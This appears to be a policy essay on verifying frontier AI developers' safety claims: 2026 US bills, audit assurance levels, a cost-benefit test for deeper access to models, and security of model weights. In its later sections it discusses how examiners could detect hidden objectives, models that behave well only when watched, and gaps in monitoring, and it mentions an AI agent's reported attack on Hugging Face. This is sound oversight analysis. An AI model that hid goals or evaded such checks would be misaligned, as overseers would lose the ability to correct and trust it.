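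Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The approval requirement would give developers a strong reason to cooperate with such monitors, because a developer that withheld evidence might be unable to release its model.

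Anthropic's draft is easier on developers. Politico published it in October, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Court review protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and the constitutional cases discussed earlier give lawmakers good reason to provide it in some form. But officials can hardly prove an imminent danger if their evidence comes from evaluators the developer selected. The requirement would be more defensible if the government could also do its own inspection first. Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate provision, on overriding state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

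Senators were also discussing a broader plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would have to justify their precautions, but the regulator would still be reading evidence they had selected. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, favoured a role for federal testing.

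### Weights and trade secrets in the proposals

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the clearest about weights, listing them among the material a developer would provide to the Energy Department. The department has more experience guarding dangerous secrets than most agencies because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But private contractors operate 16 of its 17 national laboratories, and the Trade Secrets Act generally does not cover contractors. If laboratory staff handled the weights, Congress would need to extend the criminal penalties to them, as it did in 1978 for contractors handling pesticide data.

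The July FRONTIER Act treated weights mainly as something for developers to protect. A safety framework had to explain how the company secured them, and any unauthorised access counted as a critical incident, even if it caused no harm. The Commerce Department would have made rules for protecting trade secrets in the verifiers' reports and for justifying redactions. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports. That would have helped states enforce their own laws, but each state that joined would have been another place where a list of a model's weaknesses could leak.

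*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does not specify whether "full access" to a model means working on the developer's machines or taking a copy of the weights to a government laboratory. Its concern about theft suggests the former. The framework would bar examiners from investigating business decisions, but they would still see trade secrets while working, and it has no rule for what they may do with those secrets afterwards.

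Hashim and colleagues compare who would test models and who could block them under the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and SAFE, but not how the bills treat weights or trade secrets. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's draft also omits this. SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December, so its terms could change. Developers will want the statute to specify how evaluators must handle weights and trade secrets, because their security depends more on whether an evaluator works at a controlled terminal or takes away a disk than on whether the evaluator is a public employee.

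### Enough people to do the testing

A regulator needs staff to make use of a right of access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years.

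A rough calculation suggests that an agency would not need many testers. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs 20 working days of testing in each of four subjects, such as biology, hacking, safeguards and alignment. That comes to 5 × 6 × 20 × 4 = 2,400 team-days a year. If each team works 240 days a year, ten teams would be enough, provided releases were evenly spaced. Releases rarely are, and white-box work would take longer, so the agency would need spare capacity.

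The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, because there are only about five frontier developers, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. But the government would have to compete with those developers for staff. A private system could draw on groups that already do this work, such as METR and Apollo, if the rules on independence did not exclude them.

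## Where the line between reporting and access could fall

Nearly every proposal for overseeing frontier models would require developers to report something, so the dispute is mostly about how a government should check the reports. The government could rely on penalties for lying, license private auditors, query the models itself, inspect their internals, or hold its own copy of the weights.

### The positions and their supporters

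Policymakers have come closest to agreeing on reporting. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and try to reduce them. The nine differ on outside evaluation. New York dropped a requirement for it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill became law, while Illinois kept the requirement in its bill.

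The case for reporting is that developers understand their models best and that documents put few secrets at risk. Reporting could also start soon. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises much of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, but calls the framework's transparency rules the most "build-ready" part because templates already exist.

Penalties are meant to keep the reports honest, but a fine alone deters a false report only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the developer gains by lying. Suppose an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million. If the largest possible fine were $1 million, as it is for a first violation in New York, lying would be profitable even if the regulator always found out. With a fine of $600 million, the regulator would have to catch more than one lie in six. Executives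 also risk their reputations, and knowingly lying to a federal agency can mean prison, which adds to the deterrent. But a regulator that never checks the reports will catch few lies, however large the fine.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, reached a similar view. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its example of tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence.

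Supporters of private auditors want specialists to do the checking. Bills from Representative Trahan and Senator Schiff take this approach, as does California. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Private firms can pay more than a government and change their methods faster. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which includes Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, also wants independent audits but insists that government set the standards.

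Others want officials to do their own testing of the models. OpenAI's framework would require developers to have their models tested by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Officials can draw on classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private evaluator has. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that getting this knowledge to the testers would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

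The European Commission can already inspect a model's internals, and the proposed SAFE AI Act would put American government evaluators inside the companies. The best argument for inspecting internals is that fine-tuning can bring out dangerous knowledge that prompts miss.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to proposing a state store of weights, though no prominent proposal is devoted to one. Developers that refused to give the Energy Department their weights would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, and the department would run classified tests. MIRI argues that the bill would help the government keep up with AI. With its own copy of the weights, the department could also repeat a test years later without asking the developer for anything.

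### Private audits and how far to trust them

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors in January 2026, is the fullest plan for private auditing. It proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that already examine AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have experience of this work and a stake in the proposal.

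The plan grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's result. Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, instead describe how much access an evaluator gets.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, token probabilities, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
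| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, computing records, interviews | Negligence; selective use of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any decision or process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
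| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its use of records and interviews, but METR did not test the unreleased models.

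Brundage and colleagues explain how an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might approve the flagship product without examining an internal model that has more permissions. A company might change a filter or add a tool the day after the audit. Two components might each be safe alone but dangerous together. Or the public service might have excellent security while the weights sit on a poorly protected research server. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

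Under one proposal, an auditor would assume the worst if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. A regulator could adopt the same rule. It would remove most of the benefit of refusing without requiring the developer to reveal any secrets.

The plan is weaker on what a company must do to pass an audit. Existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, as the authors acknowledge, so an auditor would often check whether a company followed its own framework, and a company with a lax framework could pass easily. This weakness, which better access would not fix, is the main reason to take seriously the coalition's demand that government write the standards.

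### Checking reports under California's law

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, defends a middle course. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, California lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks. The state can then check developers' claims and use the evidence to write better rules.

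Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed safety frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritize.

So far California has trusted developers much more than it has verified what they report. CSIS points out that SB 53 requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside auditor but does not require it to use one. The new verification law will help, but the state has until January 2028 to certify the verifiers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether evaluators should work inside the leading developers.

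California could do some checking sooner by adopting a proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology made for a federal law. Developers would file a confidential, unredacted version of each report, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes over redactions. A state official could then at least see whether a published summary omitted unfavorable findings.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. A confirmatory assessment checks how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. A robustness assessment tests the same claim by different methods. Officials can do much of a confirmatory assessment with documents and staff interviews, but they usually need access to the model for a robustness assessment. A state that could carry out only confirmatory assessments would catch careless reporting but miss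 a danger that the developer's own methods could not detect.

### A test for how far to go

A regulator could begin with the least intrusive access it needs to answer its question, and go further if the possible harm is grave, nobody can check the developer's report, or the answers conflict. This reflects the main concerns of both sides, since developers want a reason for every demand and supporters of inspection want regulators to look deeper when a mistake could kill many people.

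A simple formula shows why those three conditions matter. Let p be the chance that a developer's claim is false in a dangerous way, and H the harm that discovering this would prevent. A shallow examination misses the problem with probability m₁ and a deeper one with probability m₂. The deeper one is worthwhile if

p × (m₁ − m₂) × H > C,

where C is its extra cost, including delay, exposed secrets and any added risk of theft. Grave harm means a large H. If nobody can check a report, m₁ is close to one, because the regulator will believe a false report as readily as a true one. Conflicting answers raise p.

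Suppose there is a 1% chance that the claim is false, and deeper access would cut the chance of missing the problem from 40% to 10%. If discovery would prevent $10 billion of harm, deeper access is worth 0.01 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $30 million, which is far more than an examination costing several million dollars. If discovery would prevent only $100 million, deeper access is worth $300,000, less than the examination costs, and the regulator should not go further. Nobody knows the real numbers, but officials can often tell which of them is large.

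The least intrusive option is not always the lowest of the five degrees. Records of how a company mixed its training data may be worth more to a rival than the answers to 10,000 test questions, so a regulator that could use either should usually start with the test questions.

Developers would reasonably object that the exception for grave harm could apply so often that the rule has little effect, since an official can describe almost any frontier model as potentially catastrophic. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's framework never defines "severe risk", although several of the framework's duties depend on the term. The law should name the hazards and test results that trigger deeper access.

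Deeper access must improve the chance of finding the problem, so if m₁ and m₂ are the same, even an enormous H gives no reason to go deeper. People who fear human extinction from AI would object that when H is that large, the regulator should always use the deepest access it can get. Under the formula, they are right that so large an H can outweigh the harm to intellectual property and security when deeper access does improve that chance.

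Advocates of organisation-wide audits would object that the test starts from a question, and a regulator may not know which question to ask. The FAA never asked for the simulator result that mattered most on the 737 MAX. Requiring developers to volunteer bad results would help, as would a few deeper inspections chosen at random. Random inspections would break the least-intrusive rule in individual cases, but they would prevent developers from predicting which claims officials would leave unchecked.

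### Four claims a developer might make

#### "Our weights are well guarded"

Querying the model reveals almost nothing about who can copy it. A regulator needs on-demand access to the company's documents and staff, and a visit to the systems that store the weights. Examiners would ask for a list of every copy, including older versions and any that customers host, and of everyone who can access them. They would check this list against the login records. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, so a written assurance is not enough.

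Theft of the weights could do grave harm, so the regulator should also test the defences. A security team could try to remove a decoy file of the same size and record how long it took anyone to notice. The examiners would not need to open the real file or ask for a copy, which would give thieves a second target.

#### "Our model gives no serious help with biological weapons"

Officials should start by querying a helpful-only version of the model with their own secret questions. If it does much worse than older models that experts consider safe, and its answers have no obvious gaps that suggest hidden knowledge, queries are probably enough. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and information can also correct false alarms, so a developer whose model looks dangerous in a quick test has a reason to want a longer one.

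If a model's test result is close to the danger threshold, or the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, the regulator should fine-tune it while it stays in the developer's custody. Testing with prompts alone could miss the danger, and the harm could be very serious.

A developer can avoid much of this by conceding that the model could help. The regulator would then need to establish whether the weights are secure and whether the safeguards work. Examiners can test the safeguards largely by querying the finished product.

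#### "Our model has no hidden objective"

No degree of access can settle this claim with the methods available in 2026. A regulator should therefore ask for a narrower claim, for example that examiners searched with stated tools for a stated number of weeks and found no hidden objective.

Examiners should begin by querying the model freely, including writing the opening words of its replies, and by reading its training records, because these methods did well in the experiments described earlier. They should also study the model's activations and try steering it if it behaves inconsistently, or if the developer plans to give it powers that would make a hidden objective very dangerous, such as control over its own monitoring. In that case, even finding nothing in the internals would leave serious doubt, and the regulator might do more good by limiting what the model can do without human approval.

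#### "Our internal model is under human oversight"

Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally, so they cannot check what the company reports about it. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation says developers have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and an official would need some way to measure that oversight.

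Access to documents and staff on demand should usually be enough, provided that it continues while the company uses the model. Examiners would look at what the AI agents have permission to do, which actions need approval, and how often people refuse it. They could reject some claims of human review with simple arithmetic. If agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code each day and 20 people review them, each reviewer must check 500 changes in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each.

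Examiners should also look for undisclosed models. A company running 100,000 AI chips for 30 days uses 72 million chip-hours. If its list of training runs and services accounts for only 65 million, the other seven million need an explanation. The cause may be poor bookkeeping, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, or a model the company didn't report.

Where AI systems do most of the monitoring, examiners could have a tester attempt a forbidden action and check whether a report of it reaches a human. They would need access to the model's internals only if the logs contradicted what staff told them, or if the model appeared to behave well only when there were signs that someone would check.

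### Objections

#### Too few examiners

Brundage and colleagues suggest widening the small pool of examiners by training academics, who already have many of the skills, and by letting audit firms hire specialists for particular subjects. The Next Web reported that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. The least-intrusive test would also help, because the scarcest specialists would work only on the few questions that require them.

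Developers have limited staff too. Charnock and colleagues note that someone at the company must set up and supervise secure access, and they recommend a dedicated contact person. This is a real burden, but a company that can train a frontier model can surely spare a few people to explain it to regulators.

#### Capture

An examiner who depends on a developer may go easy on it. The Next Web reported that when METR investigated the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attacker. This shows how hard it is to investigate a frontier developer without its help, though it doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

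Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start, so that no evaluator depends on one client. The Forum represents the developers, so a compulsory levy collected and distributed by a public agency would be more independent. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors.

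Job moves are part of the problem, along with money. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives developers' reports, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and none of them was improper, but regulators who recruit from such a small field will have to rely on disclosure, waiting periods and second opinions.

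The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a government agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which will usually be a developer. Public consultation on each change would give others a chance to object.

#### False assurance

UK AISI has written that the science is too young for independent tests to certify that a model is safe, but the public may take a passed inspection to mean that it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and an inspection misses 40% of such faults but never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds no fault, the chance that the model has one is still (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4%. With a miss rate of 10%, it would be about 1%.

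A clean result is still useful, since it more than halves the risk even in the worse case. But regulators should publish what the examiners might have missed and avoid the word "safe". They should also let findings expire when the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters.

#### Delay

Developers fear that inspections will delay their releases while rivals go ahead. In a June 2026 study for GovAI, Lidiard and colleagues observed that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. These decisions show that companies will withhold a product from a market, but compulsory inspection cannot have caused them, because neither the EU nor Britain was enforcing any yet.

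OpenAI proposes a testing deadline, after which the developer may release the model. This gives testers a reason to work quickly, but it also rewards developers for cooperating slowly. To prevent that, the countdown could pause while testers wait for access the developer owes them. Testing could also start when the company first uses the model internally, often well before public release. If testers find a possible danger just before the deadline, the regulator could allow a limited release while they finish, though not of open weights.

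#### The burden on small developers

A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 12% for one with $5 million. The Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and pre-release tests a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets when it reaches the frontier.

Exempting companies with low revenue could miss dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded developer that was not prioritising a public product. It would be better to base the threshold on what a model can do or how much computing power went into it. The government could pay for a first round of queries at small companies and ask for more only if the results were worrying.

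### Models whose weights are public

When anyone can download a model's weights, as with the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested, a regulator can run every white-box test on its own servers for as long as it likes, and theft of the released weights is no longer a concern.

The developer still has the training data, the records of its own tests and any unreleased models. Examiners might want the training data to search for a backdoor, which the weights alone may not reveal. They might want the test records to learn whether the developer knew of a danger when it released the model. The developer may also run its own online service with different filters or a further-trained version, and the downloaded weights would not show how that service behaves.

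Timing matters most with open models, because the developer cannot withdraw or repair the copies people have downloaded. The questions about dangerous abilities therefore need answers before release, including what the model can do after fine-tuning, because some users will fine-tune it. Since H is larger when nobody can undo a release, the least-intrusive test would justify deeper access to an open model than to an equally capable closed one.

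After a model is published, officials can still follow what others build with it and warn the likely targets of misuse. Examiners can also learn to use white-box tools on open models before they ask a developer for access to a closed one.

### Whether any question requires a state copy

None of the four claims requires the government to keep the weights. Even at AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues have auditors inspect weights, logs and hardware at the company without taking custody of the model. Giving the government a copy would improve detection only if the developer could otherwise spoil the examination. Deeper access was worth $30 million under the figures used earlier. A second copy that added a 1% chance of a theft causing $10 billion of harm would cost $100 million in expected harm alone.

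A regulator that distrusts the developer's machines can use a third party's enclave and check the hash of the weights. Officials might also want a copy of the weights to keep their test questions secret, but an enclave protects those too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Google's 2026 pilot showed that an enclave can at least partly serve this purpose.

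Preserving evidence is a better reason. After a serious accident, investigators may need the exact version of the model that caused it, and the developer might delete it or go out of business. A legal duty to retain old versions would cover most cases. If the company were failing, a court could order it to place an encrypted copy with an independent custodian and divide the key among the company, the regulator and the court, so that any two could unlock it. The copy could still be stolen, so the custodian should keep it only until the investigation ends.

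Classified tests are the hardest case, because officials may be unable to take questions about nuclear weapon design to a company's premises or reveal them to its staff. The developer could instead load the model onto an isolated government system for the length of the test, with security-cleared employees present, and confirm afterwards that the examiners had erased it. Developers already supply models to government customers on classified networks, so this is practical. The state would physically hold the weights for a few weeks but would have no reason to keep them after the test.
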